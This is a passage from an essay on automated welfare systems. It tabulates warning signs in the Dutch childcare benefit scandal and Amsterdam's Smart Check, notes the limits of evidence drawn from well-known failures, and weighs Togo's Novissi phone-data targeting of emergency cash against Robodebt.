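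| Childcare benefit | Could anyone defend the rule's inputs? | The model used nationality | The list of inputs |
| Childcare benefit | Could anyone defend the rule's consequences? | Families repaid a whole year's benefit over small gaps | Bills far larger than the amount in doubt; the Ombudsman's 2017 report |
| Childcare benefit | Could people appeal? | Courts upheld full repayment until 2019 | Courts treated small gaps and outright fraud alike |
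| Smart Check | Did the rule treat groups fairly and work better? | Bias reversed, and investigations rose | Training cases far more suspicious than real ones |
| Smart Check | Could the city justify it to those affected? | Claimants' representatives rejected it | The council's letter of March 2022 |

Nobody needed advanced statistics to spot any of these signs. Most could be found by working through one case or reading an existing document, though a statistician would have been more likely than a claimant to see why the gap in Smart Check's training data mattered.

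These cases can't show how often automated benefit systems fail, because they are well known for having gone wrong or because the city gave journalists access. They also can't show how reliably early warnings predict failure. Plenty of government projects probably turn out fine despite a lawyer's concerns or an advisory council's objections, and those projects rarely get written about. We would need to know how many successful systems had the same warnings, and that evidence is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies actually use.

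In a more encouraging case, Togo's government used the Novissi programme to send emergency cash to people's phones during the pandemic. It had no national register of who was poor, so researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports, based on survey data, that the model reduced exclusion errors, in which poor people miss out, by 4–21% relative to the geographic targeting the government was considering. The model's exclusion errors were still 9–35% higher than those the researchers estimated for a full register of household incomes.

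This is good evidence for the rule, although some of the evaluators had helped design it. It is weaker evidence about the institution, because accurate targeting doesn't show whether a poor person whom the model missed could get anyone to reconsider. The stakes of an error also differed. Novissi used a model to choose who received extra money in an emergency, so a mistake left someone without help they needed, whereas Robodebt's mistakes took money from people who already had a right to it.
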